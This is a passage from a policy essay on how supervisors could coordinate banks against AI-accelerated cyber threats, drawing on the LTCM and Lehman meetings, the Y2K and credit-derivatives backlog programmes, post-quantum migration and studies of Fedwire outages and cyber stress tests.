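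An AI cyber threat is harder still to assess, because nobody can list undiscovered flaws, and a bank may not know which components its suppliers use. Once researchers identify a flaw in a particular product, banks can look for that product on their systems, and supervisors can ask how many still run the flawed version. A rescue meeting is therefore better suited to a specific flaw than to the general danger from a new model. Supervisors would have to question many banks at once, because questioning only one could point attackers to that bank.

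Money solved most of the problem in 1998 because LTCM needed capital to avoid selling in a panic, and the consortium provided it. The firms were also buying 90 percent of the fund, so they could hope to recover some or all of their investment. Each had to weigh the risk of losing its contribution against the loss it expected if LTCM defaulted. A bank that pays for an urgent patch does not get the money back, and it may spend more than it saves itself, as in the earlier ten-bank example. The money can only hire people to write, test and install the repair, which takes time.

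Money could still help where there are too few people to do the work. Anthropic gave open source groups $4 million when it launched Project Glasswing. The LTCM consortium raised about 900 times as much in two days. If large banks each contributed a small fraction of what they paid in 1998, volunteer maintainers could hire help to handle the large number of vulnerability reports. A meeting that secured this funding would be useful, although the benefit would take months to arrive.

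Deadlines helped too. LTCM might have defaulted on Wednesday 23 September 1998, and the Lehman consortium had until Asian markets opened on Sunday night, New York time. Both deadlines came from the markets, so nobody could bargain for an extension. Banks have no such deadline for patching, because attackers do not announce when they will strike. A bank that patches a week late will usually come to no harm. The best substitute is a software maker's planned release date for a patch, because attackers can then start studying the patch to find the flaw. A supervisor could also ask banks to finish certain repairs before open-weight models are likely to match GPT-6.2 Astra. But nobody can be sure of that date, so banks will find it easier to ignore.

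Finally, the firms had to believe what officials told them about failure. In 1998 McDonough could point to the previous month's market turmoil, and nobody had suggested that public money was available. Paulson's threat in 2008 was less believable after Bear Stearns. Cox told Valukas that most of the bankers probably took it for a negotiating position, and the New York Fed's secret lending limit suggests they were partly right. The banks offered their money anyway, so their doubts were not why the rescue failed.

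Officials warning about AI have no comparable recent disaster to point to, but they can make the danger more believable by describing a specific failure, such as a week in which several large banks cannot send payments because of the same flaw. They also need to say what help would be available, since central bank loans cannot restore corrupted accounts.

Lehman's collapse shows the danger of leaving out someone whose consent is essential. The American banks were ready to pay, but they could not provide the guarantee or change British rules. Bank chiefs meeting about a software flaw could agree on a plan and still have to wait for the software's maker to release a patch. Before calling such a meeting, officials should work out who has to act and which foreign authority might have to approve the action.

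### The moral hazard objection

Firms may take bigger risks if they expect someone to limit their losses. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to official rescues. Greenspan accepted that it applied to LTCM even though the government had only helped the creditors to talk. Tyler Cowen argued in *Bailout of Long-Term Capital* that the 2008 crisis might have been milder if regulators had been less concerned with protecting the fund's creditors.

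Greenspan replied that the rescue was meant to prevent a panic, and that any benefit to the owners was an unfortunate by-product. He doubted that a fire sale would teach investors the right lesson, because it would make them fearful rather than better at judging risk. The owners had also lost most of their investment, and the firms that had lent to LTCM too freely paid for the rescue.

This defence is good where the owners are concerned but weaker for the creditors. By Greenspan's own account, the creditors had failed to test how much they could lose, and the meeting helped them avoid the worst consequences. A lender who expects the Federal Reserve to organise the next rescue has less reason to be careful. Still, the 2008 crisis is hard to trace to a meeting that cost the creditors $3.6 billion. The Bear Stearns rescue, which put public money at risk, probably did more to make lenders expect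 rescues.

Refusing a rescue does not reliably remove expectations of future rescues. In the week before Lehman failed, Patricia Mosser, a senior New York Fed official, wrote that bankruptcy would be a mess but "fixes the moral hazard problem". The government rescued AIG one day after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) found that these inconsistent decisions added to the panic. An authority that is likely to give in when the danger is great enough will do better to set the terms of its help in advance than to promise none.

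The objection applies little to a meeting that only shares warnings or coordinates patches, because each bank still pays for its own repairs and bears its own losses. It matters more if authorities or other banks start covering the cost of failures. A bank that could count on emergency loans whenever its systems broke down would have less reason to maintain good backups. And if banks paid to fix a commercial product, its maker would have less reason to write secure code. In 1998, the firms that had let the danger grow paid to contain it. Supervisors could follow that example by pressing commercial software makers to fund their own repairs and reserving any shared money for open source code.

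## Two repair programmes: the year 2000 problem and the credit derivatives backlog

American authorities twice got private firms to repair shared systems before anything had failed, whereas the rescue meetings of 1998 and 2008 began when a firm was days from default. The first effort dealt with the year 2000 problem, took about three and a half years and covered every bank in the country. The second, in 2005 and 2006, dealt with unfinished paperwork at 14 credit derivatives dealers. In both cases each firm had to fix its own systems, as each bank must when it patches a software flaw.

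### A flaw with a known date

To save memory, early programmers often stored only the last two digits of a year, so their programs would read 2000 as 1900. To calculate the length of a three-year loan made in 1998, such a program would subtract 98 from 01 and get minus 97 years. The Federal Reserve warned Congress that programs might produce inaccurate information or stop altogether. Inaccurate information was the greater danger, because a bank could pass it to other banks before anyone noticed.

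Correcting a single date was easy, but dates appeared throughout a bank's software, much of it decades old, and banks constantly sent each other dated messages. In *Year 2000 progress of the banking and financial services sector*, Federal Reserve governor Edward Kelley (1998) described the stakes as "nothing less than the preservation of a safe and sound financial system".

US bank regulators coordinated their response through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common procedures for examiners. The council first alerted senior bank managers in mid-1996, according to Mondaq (1999). It then divided the work into five phases, which BankersOnline listed as awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Banks had to list their affected systems, repair the code, test it and put it into use.

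Banks had to substantially finish testing their own systems by 31 December 1998 and testing with outside service providers by 31 March 1999. The repaired systems were due to be in use by the end of June, which left six months to fix anything that went wrong. One questioner asked the OCC what "substantial" completion meant. The question was fair because a bank with one untested payment system might have thought it had complied.

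Examiners checked the work at every bank. The Federal Reserve said in 1997 that it would examine each bank under its jurisdiction by mid-1998 and review progress at every later examination. The FDIC planned to assess all 5,867 institutions it supervised. Examiners also visited the companies that processed data for banks. In its second round of examinations, the OCC found that banks corrected most testing problems quickly, but that testing took longer and cost more than they had expected.

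Examiners rated each bank's progress, and a poor rating could lead to a formal order. In November 1997 the Federal Reserve and other regulators issued the first such orders, against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation, a small banking group in Georgia. Other small banks therefore could not assume that regulators would focus only on the largest ones. In October 1998 the agencies turned the main parts of their guidance into standards they could enforce directly.

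Banks also had to test their systems together. BankersOnline's *Regulatory Agencies Doing Y2K Work* reports that the Federal Reserve opened its critical systems to customers for these tests. In March and April 1999, hundreds of securities firms spent several weekends simulating trades dated around the New Year. By August, 99 percent of federally insured institutions had finished testing their critical systems, according to FFIEC's *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are Prepared* (1999).

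American regulators could not examine most foreign banks. In April 1998 the international committees for banking, insurance, securities and payment systems set up the Joint Year 2000 Council. It had no power to give orders, but it published guidance, brought supervisors together to compare progress and helped them prepare to contact each other over the New Year weekend.

### Legal protection and emergency cash

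Companies were reluctant to tell customers whether their products would work after 1999, because a plaintiff might use the answer against them in court. Competitors who discussed the problem also risked breaking antitrust law. Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act.

Under the Act, a plaintiff generally could not use a company's labelled "readiness disclosure" to prove that the disclosure was true, so a software maker could warn that its product mishandled dates without giving customers an admission to use in court. Someone suing over a false statement had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company knew the statement was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. The Act also gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption for working together on the problem, though not for boycotts or price-fixing. Federal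 agencies could collect information that the public could not request and plaintiffs could not use.

The Act protected what companies said, but customers could still sue over a product that failed. It is hard to tell how much more information companies shared as a result. Regulators could already demand answers from banks, so the Act probably had more effect on what software vendors were willing to disclose.

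A similar law for software flaws would have to treat publication differently, because attackers can use a published vulnerability immediately, whereas criminals gained little from learning that a program mishandled the year 2000. The Act's protection for information given confidentially to agencies is therefore the better model. In April 2026, firms asked the Treasury for similar protection for prompt incident reports.

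Repairs could not remove the danger of a panic, because even a bank with perfect software would have run short of cash if enough depositors had made withdrawals in December 1999. *Year 2000 progress* (Kelley, 1999) described the Federal Reserve's plans to provide enough currency and liquidity and to maintain public confidence. The Fed ordered extra banknotes, and from October 1999 to April 2000 it offered banks a special lending facility at 1.5 percentage points above its target rate for overnight loans between banks. Banks needed collateral but did not have to try other lenders first, and they borrowed little from the facility.

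### Did the effort prevent failures?

The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on the year 2000 problem at about $100 billion. Few serious failures occurred in January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the spending was the reason.

Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia started late and spent much less, yet had few serious problems. Many small American businesses did almost nothing and also avoided serious trouble. If the danger had been as great as officials feared, some of them should have suffered badly.

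The comparison is informative but not decisive, because late starters could install software that multinational companies had already repaired, and some depended less on computers. Old software that remained in use did sometimes fail. A few days before the New Year, thousands of card terminals that HSBC had supplied to British shops began rejecting payments because they looked ahead to dates in 2000. In January, some American shops that had not installed a free update to the card-processing program ICVerify charged customers repeatedly for the same purchase.

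Both faults were small and soon repaired, so waiting to see what broke could have been cheaper for a less important system. But it would have been a poor policy for a bank's ledger, where a wrong date could corrupt thousands of interest calculations and the errors could reach other banks the same day. The programme probably prevented serious trouble at banks, even if the economy as a whole spent too much. Banks also learned from it, and FFIEC's *Lessons Learned from the Year 2000 Project* (2000) urged them to apply the experience to later projects and to technology risk generally.

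### The unconfirmed trades

In a credit derivative, one party pays a regular premium and the other compensates it if a named company defaults. The two sides usually agreed the trade first and confirmed its terms in writing later. By 2005 dealers had fallen far behind with these confirmations. Congress's audit office, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), investigated the backlog in 2007.

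Much of the work was manual, as GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007) describes. A dealer would fax a confirmation to its customer, who compared it with its own records, signed it and faxed it back. Average weekly volume at large firms rose from 644 trades in 2004 to 1,450 in 2005, and the clerks could not keep up. At the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they had made that month. About 63 percent had been unconfirmed for over 30 days.

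Customers made the backlog worse by transferring trades. A hedge fund that wanted to leave a contract would pass its side to another firm, often without telling the original dealer. The dealer might not find out until a premium arrived from an unfamiliar firm, which could take 90 days or more. Transfers made up 13 percent of trades but 40 percent of those unconfirmed for over 30 days.

The standard contract already required the dealer's written consent to a transfer. Every dealer gained from accurate records, but a dealer that insisted on consent would lose business to more lenient rivals. Regulators recognised this as a collective action problem. It resembled the piecemeal version of the ten-bank example.

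American bank examiners had known about backlogs at individual banks since late 2003, and Britain's FSA wrote to dealers in February 2005. But no regulator oversaw all 14 dealers or knew the size of the total backlog. In September 2005 the New York Fed called in the dealers and their American, British, German and Swiss regulators. The next month the dealers sent the New York Fed a written plan, with targets for trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days.

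| End of month | Target reduction | Actual reduction | Trades unconfirmed for over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | – | – | 97,650 |
| January 2006 | 30% | 54% | 45,288 |
| April 2006 | 50% | 72% | 27,405 |
| June 2006 | 70% | 84% | 15,997 |
| October 2006 | – | 94% | 5,558 |

To clear old trades, staff from pairs of firms met in person and compared their records until almost everything matched. Dealers also cancelled trades that offset each other. For new trades, they replaced faxes with an automated matching service, and the share of trades confirmed electronically rose from 46 to 85 percent in thirteen months.

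The dealers handled transfers through a protocol from their industry association, under which a customer had to get the original dealer's consent electronically. Some customers held back because they feared slow answers, so the dealers promised to reply within two hours. About 2,000 firms had signed by the end of November 2005. The number of transferred trades unconfirmed for over 30 days fell from around 39,500 to 940 in a year.

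The New York Fed was only partly responsible for the progress. The matching service had existed since 2003, and the association published its protocol shortly before the September meeting. The dealers beat their first target by so much that it may have been too easy. But the association had been trying to fix transfers since 2002 without success. Dealers and other market participants told GAO that the regulators' initiative was instrumental and helped persuade reluctant customers to sign. They had some reason to speak well of their supervisors, but the timing supports their account.

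The improvement mostly lasted. By March 2007, four more dealers had begun reporting and trading had grown. That month, 11,940 trades had been unconfirmed for over 30 days, equal to 3.4 percent of the month's trades, compared with about 75 percent in September 2005. *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen* used a different measure and reported that the average backlog grew from 5.5 days of business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007. In *Energy and Commerce Leadership Releases GAO Report* (2007), leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce commended the progress but wanted more.

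The programme improved the records of these trades, but did not limit how much risk firms took with them. In 2008 the insurer AIG needed rescuing partly because of the credit derivatives it had sold. A supervisor that gets every bank to patch on time could likewise fail to reduce other dangers, such as dependence on a single cloud provider.

### From a meeting to a programme

In September 2005 the New York Fed called in a small group of large firms about a weakness they shared, as Bessent and Powell did in April 2026. The follow-up was different. Within weeks of the 2005 meeting, the dealers had agreed what to count, how much to reduce it and by what dates. They then supplied figures every month and returned to the New York Fed in February and September 2006.

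Supervisors could track the credit derivatives backlog reliably because a trade is either confirmed or not, and its age is easy to measure. Counting patched flaws would be less reliable, because a bank could improve its score by fixing a hundred easy ones and leaving the worst. It would be harder to manipulate a count of critical flaws that are still open after a set period on systems that handle payments.

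Firms also needed some assurance that their figures would not embarrass them. The dealers sent their numbers to a data company, Markit, which gave the regulators only the combined total. This made the dealers more willing to cooperate, but a slow firm could go unnoticed if the others were fast. The same arrangement would have a further advantage for unpatched systems, because a list of the slowest banks would help attackers. Each bank's supervisor would still need to see that bank's figures.

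The year 2000 programme had formal sanctions. GAO mentions no fines in the derivatives case, but the dealers had other reasons to keep their promises, because supervisors continued to examine them and other dealers could watch them. Most transferred trades ended up with another dealer, so the original dealer would soon find out if that dealer had accepted a transfer without consent. Banks cannot easily see whether other banks have patched their internal systems, so examiners would have to do more of the checking.

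### Repairs without an end date

The year 2000 programme had a known end date that nobody could postpone, so boards could approve a budget for it. Repairing software flaws has no end date, because a bank that fixes all its current flaws will later have new ones.

The derivatives programme is a better model for this, because new trades also arrived every day. Besides reducing the old backlog, the dealers promised to confirm eligible trades electronically within five business days, and a limit of this kind can stay in force indefinitely. In October 2006 they met the limit for 84 percent of the trades they confirmed electronically.

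When a backlog is steady, the number of open flaws equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average number of days taken to repair one. A bank that receives five flaws a day and takes an average of 30 days to repair each has 150 open. If AI doubles the arrivals to ten a day, the bank must cut its average repair time to 15 days to keep the backlog at 150. Dealers achieved a similar improvement by automating a routine comparison. Banks can automate some of their patch testing, but a mistake may stop payments, so a very short deadline for repairs could do more harm than good.

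### Replacing the encryption that banks share

In late 2026 banks faced a repair that combined features of both programmes, the move to post-quantum cryptography. Banks use encryption to keep messages secret and digital signatures to prove who sent them. Many common methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with others meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

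Two of the main replacements, the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

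The attack is "quasi-polynomial", so the work it requires grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected. Suppose one attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps on a problem of size *n*, and another takes *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup>. Doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the first attack's steps by a number with 309 digits, but the second's by only about two million. These are not the formulas for Anthropic's attack, but they show why making keys larger, a usual remedy for a weakened method, may add less safety than people had assumed.

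A panel of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, at the sizes in use, the new attack needs far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving away from the old methods, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

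A separate set of discoveries may be more urgent, but the public knows much less about it. On 2 December US security agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that the companies did not say which methods are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it requires a quantum computer.

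Withholding the details is defensible while vulnerable systems remain in use, because publishing them would help attackers, as publishing a patch does. But a bank that does not know which method is weak cannot decide what to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that panic is an expensive way to make a major upgrade, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak. A narrower step would be for the government to tell financial supervisors, in confidence, which methods banks should remove first. The National Security Agency has published such advice, but mainly for classified and military networks.

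British authorities have gone furthest in pressing banks. The country's timetable for moving to quantum-safe encryption calls for assessments and plans by 2028, priority upgrades by 2031 and completion by 2035. The NCSC has kept these dates. On 1 December Katharine Braddick, who heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, told Parliament that regulators were concerned about the recent research. Banks and insurers should prepare contingency plans, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). The next day the Bank of England told lenders to move faster, according to a Reuters report relayed in The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026). It did so at the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, which brings regulators together with senior people from financial firms and infrastructure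 providers (Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades*, 2026). Neither article on the Bank's message mentions a new deadline, so a bank could reasonably wonder whether the 2031 deadline still applies.

Pape (2026) reported in *Trump moves up federal quantum-encryption deadlines* that two US executive orders had brought federal deadlines forward to 2030. Banks had less direction. In September, Meghji (2026) argued in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* that their hardest deadline came from SWIFT and foreign supervisors rather than from Washington. On 4 December, Sexton (2026) was still asking in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data* whether the Federal Reserve would repeat the warnings from abroad.

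Technology companies have set nearer dates. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain keys used to verify websites' identities, according to BagheeraAltered. A bank whose site depends on one of these keys must replace it or lose Chrome's trust, so a browser maker has set both a firm deadline and an automatic penalty for that part of the bank's systems.

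Supervisors could set comparable dates for changing the encryption on connections between banks. Both ends of a connection must support the new method, so this is the all-or-nothing version of the patching problem, in which firm promises from every bank can be enough. Banks could first list where they use encryption, including in suppliers' products, and then report the share of their important connections that had changed. As in 1999, they would have to test the new methods together.

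Waiting until 2035 to replace old encryption is risky even if no quantum computer can break it by then, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption is broken. If a bank sends a mortgage file in 2034 using an old method, and the customer's details should stay private for ten years, that method has to stay secure until 2044.

A new encryption method may itself need replacing, unlike a corrected date. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview broke small test versions of HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. No deployed system used HAWK, but the lattice results came four months later. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the ability to change methods while keeping systems secure and running. Supervisors could check for this ability by asking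 banks to replace the method on one payment connection and timing the change.

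## How an outage at one bank spreads through payments

Some attacks will succeed however well banks repair their software, and other banks may first notice when expected payments do not arrive. Banks fund much of what they send each day from what they receive, so an outage at one bank can leave others short of cash even when their own computers are working. Economists have studied this mainly through Fedwire, where payments settle one at a time and are final.

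### Four banks and $200 million

Suppose four banks hold a total of $200 million in their accounts at the central bank. During the day, Bank A has to pay $60 million to B, $30 million to C and $10 million to D. B has to pay $50 million to A and $30 million to C. C has to pay $40 million to A and $20 million to D, and D has to pay $10 million to A and $20 million to B. Each bank receives as much as it sends, so on a normal day all four end with the balance they started with.

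Now an attack leaves Bank A unable to send payments. It can still receive them, because the central bank needs only the sender's instruction to move the money. The table shows how the day could end, in millions of dollars.

| | Opening balance | Others pay in full | B and C run out of cash | Others stop paying A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Bank B | 40 | −20 | 0 | 30 |
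| Bank C | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Bank D | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Payments not made | – | 100 | 140 | 200 |

If the other banks pay everything they owe, A finishes with as much cash as the whole system started with, and B has to borrow $20 million. If B can't borrow and pays A first, it has only $10 million left for C. C then pays A and has nothing left for D. B's $20 million shortage has stopped another $40 million of payments, and a loan to B would have prevented this.

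The other banks could instead stop paying A. That leaves them with plenty of cash, but A's customers do not get their $100 million. The banks would also have to know that A is the one in trouble, because banks that notice only that money is missing may stop paying everyone.

### Replaying a year of Fedwire payments

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, ran a similar exercise with real Fedwire payments from 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion a day. The five most active banks accounted for close to half of all payments by value. The economists assumed that one of these five received payments all day but sent none, while the other banks carried on as usual. They then recalculated how much cash each of the other banks would have had at the end of the day.

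A bank counted as impaired if its closing balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. Suppose Bank D's balance averages $30 million with a standard deviation of $4 million. Its threshold is then $22 million, so it would count as impaired with the $20 million it has left when everyone pays in full, even though it has met all its obligations. The measure therefore identifies banks with unusually little cash, which may be far from failing.

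On average, an outage at one of the top five banks impaired only 6 percent of banks, but these held 38 percent of bank assets, because the largest banks send so much of their money to each other. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), puts the average share of assets at 31 percent, which is the safer figure to use. The two figures may differ because only the first includes the attacked bank. The earlier paper also gives a figure of just over 30 percent without it.

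An attacker can do more damage by choosing the day. The damage was about 11 percent greater on dates when payments are predictably heavy, and 63 percent greater on the worst day for each bank, though an attacker would need to know a lot about the network to pick that day. *When It Rains, It Pours*, by the same economists, found that changes in payments at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic made the system about 50 percent more vulnerable than in the rest of 2020. Supervisors therefore can't treat a cyberattack and a market panic as independent risks that are unlikely to coincide.

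Outages at a well-chosen group of small banks, those with less than $10 billion in assets, would also have impaired one of the five largest banks on 23 of the 250 days. Including the US branches of foreign banks, which send a lot of money for their size, raises the number to 180 days. On at least half of those days, outages at one or two institutions would have been enough. An attacker would need to choose the right institutions, but a supervisor who concentrates on banks with the most assets could easily overlook them.

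The economists then let banks react by hoarding cash. In this version, a bank stopped sending payments for the rest of the day once the gap between what it had sent and received exceeded its largest gap of the year. Hoarding made little difference to the share of banks that were short of cash, because a bank that stops paying also protects its own balance, but it stopped many more payments. The missing payments, including those of the attacked bank, could exceed two and a half times a day's US economic output. The hoarding banks alone withheld payments worth about three-quarters of a day's output on average.

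If the outage continued, the estimated cash needed to bring impaired banks back to their thresholds would rise from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth, more than a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. That estimate assumes that healthy banks keep paying the bank with the outage for a week, which they almost certainly wouldn't. It is better read as the cash needed if nothing else were done than as a forecast of what the Federal Reserve would have to lend.

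### An attack on a payments supplier

Better evidence on how banks react comes from a real attack, which Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* using confidential Federal Reserve data. The attack lasted several days and hit a technology company that more than 50 banks and other institutions used to send Fedwire payments. Kotidis and Schreft do not name the company or give the date. When the company discovered the attack, it took its systems offline to limit the damage, which cut off its customers.

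The customers could still reach Fedwire through a website or by telephone, but their staff needed prior authorisation and had to prove their identity. On the first day, only 74 percent of the customers sent any payments, compared with 93 percent normally. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the attack reduced the value of the customers' payments by 46 percent. Since these customers normally sent 0.7 percent of all Fedwire payments by value, the attack disrupted about 0.32 percent of the total. Without the slower website and telephone methods, the whole 0.7 percent would have stopped.

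The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. Without the payments made after the usual 6:30 p.m. close, the first day's fall would have been 51 percent instead of 46. Banks used the extra hours to send their largest payments, which moved the most cash for the least manual work. The extension may have helped less than these figures suggest, because some banks may have put off payments once they knew they had more time.

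Restoring the company's service helped more. On the last day, when over a third of its customers had probably been reconnected, the attack disrupted 0.12 percent of Fedwire payments. It would have disrupted 0.33 percent if none had been. A central bank can keep its own system open, but it depends on the supplier to restore these connections.

The outage also affected banks that had never used the company. A bank's receipts fell by about 0.7 percent on the first day for each additional percentage point of its incoming payments that normally came from the company's customers. Small banks with little cash in reserve became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral. Some larger banks borrowed in the market, and the very largest drew on their reserves. These banks also made payments in the evening. Kotidis and Schreft found no significant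 fall in the total they sent that day, so the disruption spread no further.

The 2023 draft of *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* found that size made almost no difference to how well the banks that used the company kept sending payments. The abstract of the 2025 journal version reports that large banks did better. If that is right, supervisors should give small banks more help practising the manual methods.

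The study is strong evidence that cash, longer hours and manual methods can contain a small outage, but much weaker evidence about a large one. The top five banks in the Fedwire simulation each sent an average of about 10 percent of all payments, about 14 times as much as all the company's customers combined. Fedwire staff usually accept three payments per telephone call, so a bank with 60,000 payments to make would need 20,000 calls.

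### When depositors leave

Neither study covers how depositors might react. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) considers companies, investment funds and other institutions that keep large deposits in banks for payroll, trading and bills. Such a depositor may think its bank is solvent and still move its money for fear of losing access to it. News of an attack on one bank may also cause withdrawals at another that might have the same weakness.

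Depositors may have less incentive to run on the attacked bank because, as Eisenbach and colleagues point out, rushing to withdraw achieves nothing if the bank can't make payments. The danger of a run may therefore be greater at banks that are still working, which makes early and reliable information about them valuable.

Duffie and Younger studied twelve large American banking groups that held $2.8 trillion of these deposits in late 2018. The groups had enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 78 percent of the deposits, but their cash at the Federal Reserve covered only about 25 percent. American liquidity rules assume that banks lose 25 to 40 percent of such deposits over 30 days, depending on the type of deposit. Duffie and Younger also tested losses of 50 and 75 percent and concluded that the groups could survive a fairly extreme run.

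That is reassuring about the average large bank in 2018, but less so about banks that specialise in holding securities for investors, whose coverage was closer to 50 percent. A 75 percent outflow would have forced them to borrow. Payments could slow even if every bank survived, because customers might refuse to send money through banks they did not trust. Duffie and Younger therefore suggested an "emergency payment node", a simple bank that would open only in emergencies to handle payments between important financial firms. Private banks have little reason to pay for a backup that mostly benefits others, so a public authority would probably have to provide it.

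A cyberattack can also cut off funding without anyone losing confidence. In the repo market, firms borrow cash by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back, often the next day. Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik (2026), in *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding*, simulated outages at the lenders in one part of this market. The worst disrupted more than $100 billion of funding and raised interest rates by over half a percentage point. Asset managers, mainly money market funds, posed the greatest danger because they lend the most. Improving security at these funds reduced the risk more than improving it at any other type of lender, but bank examiners do not supervise the funds.

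### Working by hand

In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the American broker-dealer of ICBC, a Chinese bank, forced the unit to settle trades without its usual systems. According to press reports at the time, staff sent settlement details to other firms by messenger on a USB stick. The unit temporarily owed about $9 billion to BNY, the bank that handled its settlements, and ICBC put in money to cover the debt.

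The manual method helped settle trades, but it did not supply the missing cash. The Bank of New York could borrow from the discount window in 1985, but ICBC's unit was a broker-dealer, and in normal times only banks and similar institutions have that access. Having a wealthy parent therefore mattered a great deal. A broker without one might have defaulted while its staff were still copying files. The case suggests that one firm can improvise during an outage, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if dozens of firms needed messengers in the same week.

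When ransomware hit the trading software company ION in January 2023, several banks and brokers had to process trades manually. One broker, StoneX, could not run its usual checks on payments and transfers, which delayed its clearing services. A firm working manually may therefore have to choose between speed and its fraud controls.

Switching to another payment system can also use up cash. Banks send about $1.7 trillion a day through CHIPS, a private system that offsets payments against each other, so a bank that owes $100 million and is due $90 million needs only $10 million. Fedwire does not offset payments. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if CHIPS failed and its payments moved to Fedwire, banks would on average have to send extra payments worth three times their reserves. A bank's backup plan can therefore work in its own tests but fail when every other bank uses the same plan at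 once.

### Where central bank cash stops helping

The Fedwire simulation includes one attack through a shared supplier. Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that a company serving several large and medium-sized banks had failed, and banks holding an average of 60 percent of assets became impaired. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) estimates that catastrophic events at such suppliers could cost large institutions up to about 60 times as much as routine incidents, mostly through interrupted business. But none of these studies simulates an attack through a common software component that stops hundreds of banks and their backup systems at once.

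The four-bank example shows why that would be a different problem. If A and B can't send payments, C has to borrow $30 million to pay everyone. Even then, $180 million of the day's $270 million in payments does not go through, because A and B were supposed to send it. If none of the four banks can send, no payments go through, even though no bank is short of cash. Lending helps healthy banks that are waiting for money, but as more banks lose the ability to send payments, the central bank can do more good by giving them another way to send them.

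The Federal Reserve already has backup methods for sending payments, and supervisors could prepare banks to use them before an attack. They could check that every bank has authorised staff, working identity tokens and a ranked list of its most important payments, then ask it to send a day's largest payments without its supplier. This exercise would be of little use if the web service or the bank's own records relied on the software that had failed. Longer opening hours give banks more time to use slow methods, but don't help a bank that can't send anything.

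Banks also need to arrange emergency borrowing in advance, because a small bank that has not pledged collateral or completed the paperwork may be unable to borrow on the day it runs short. A lending facility like the one the Federal Reserve opened in 1999 could discourage banks from hoarding liquidity during a cyberattack. Eisenbach and colleagues add that authorities could temporarily relax liquidity rules, identify the affected banks or certify that important ones are safe. A central bank can quickly see which banks have stopped sending payments, but it cannot tell from this whether the others are free of intruders. If it certified a bank that later turned out to be infected, people would have less reason to believe its next announcement.

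Most of these measures would fail if a bank's records were corrupted, since loans cannot repair records. A bank that doubts its balances shouldn't use a faster way to send payments, because it might send the wrong amounts and Fedwire payments are final. Eisenbach and colleagues calculated what would happen if missing payments became permanent losses, as they might if a bank could never rebuild its accounts. At the worst-hit 5 percent of impaired banks, the losses would equal at least 37 percent of core capital. To prevent such losses, the authorities might have to close banks for a few days while the affected ones restored their records.

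## The Bank of England and ECB cyber stress tests

Supervisors can ask banks to rehearse restoring damaged records before an attack. In a cyber stress test, the supervisor describes a severe attack, tells banks to assume it has succeeded, and asks how they would keep serving customers and recover. The Bank of England ran such tests in 2022 and 2024, and the ECB ran one in 2024. All three predate Mythos Preview, but banks had to make many of the decisions they would face in an AI-assisted attack.

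### What a cyber stress test measures

In a capital stress test, a supervisor describes a recession, estimates how far each bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets would fall, and compares the result with a legal minimum and with other banks' results. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) points out that a cyber stress test has no equivalent figure. A bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to send a payment. Supervisors therefore look at how long the bank takes to restore a service, how much data it loses and how much the interruption harms others.

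Recovery time and data loss are separate measures. Suppose a bank aims to restore its ledger within six hours and to lose no more than one hour of transactions. The ledger fails at noon, and the bank has a working copy by 5 p.m., so it meets the first target. But if its last clean backup dates from midnight, it has lost twelve hours of transactions and missed the second target.

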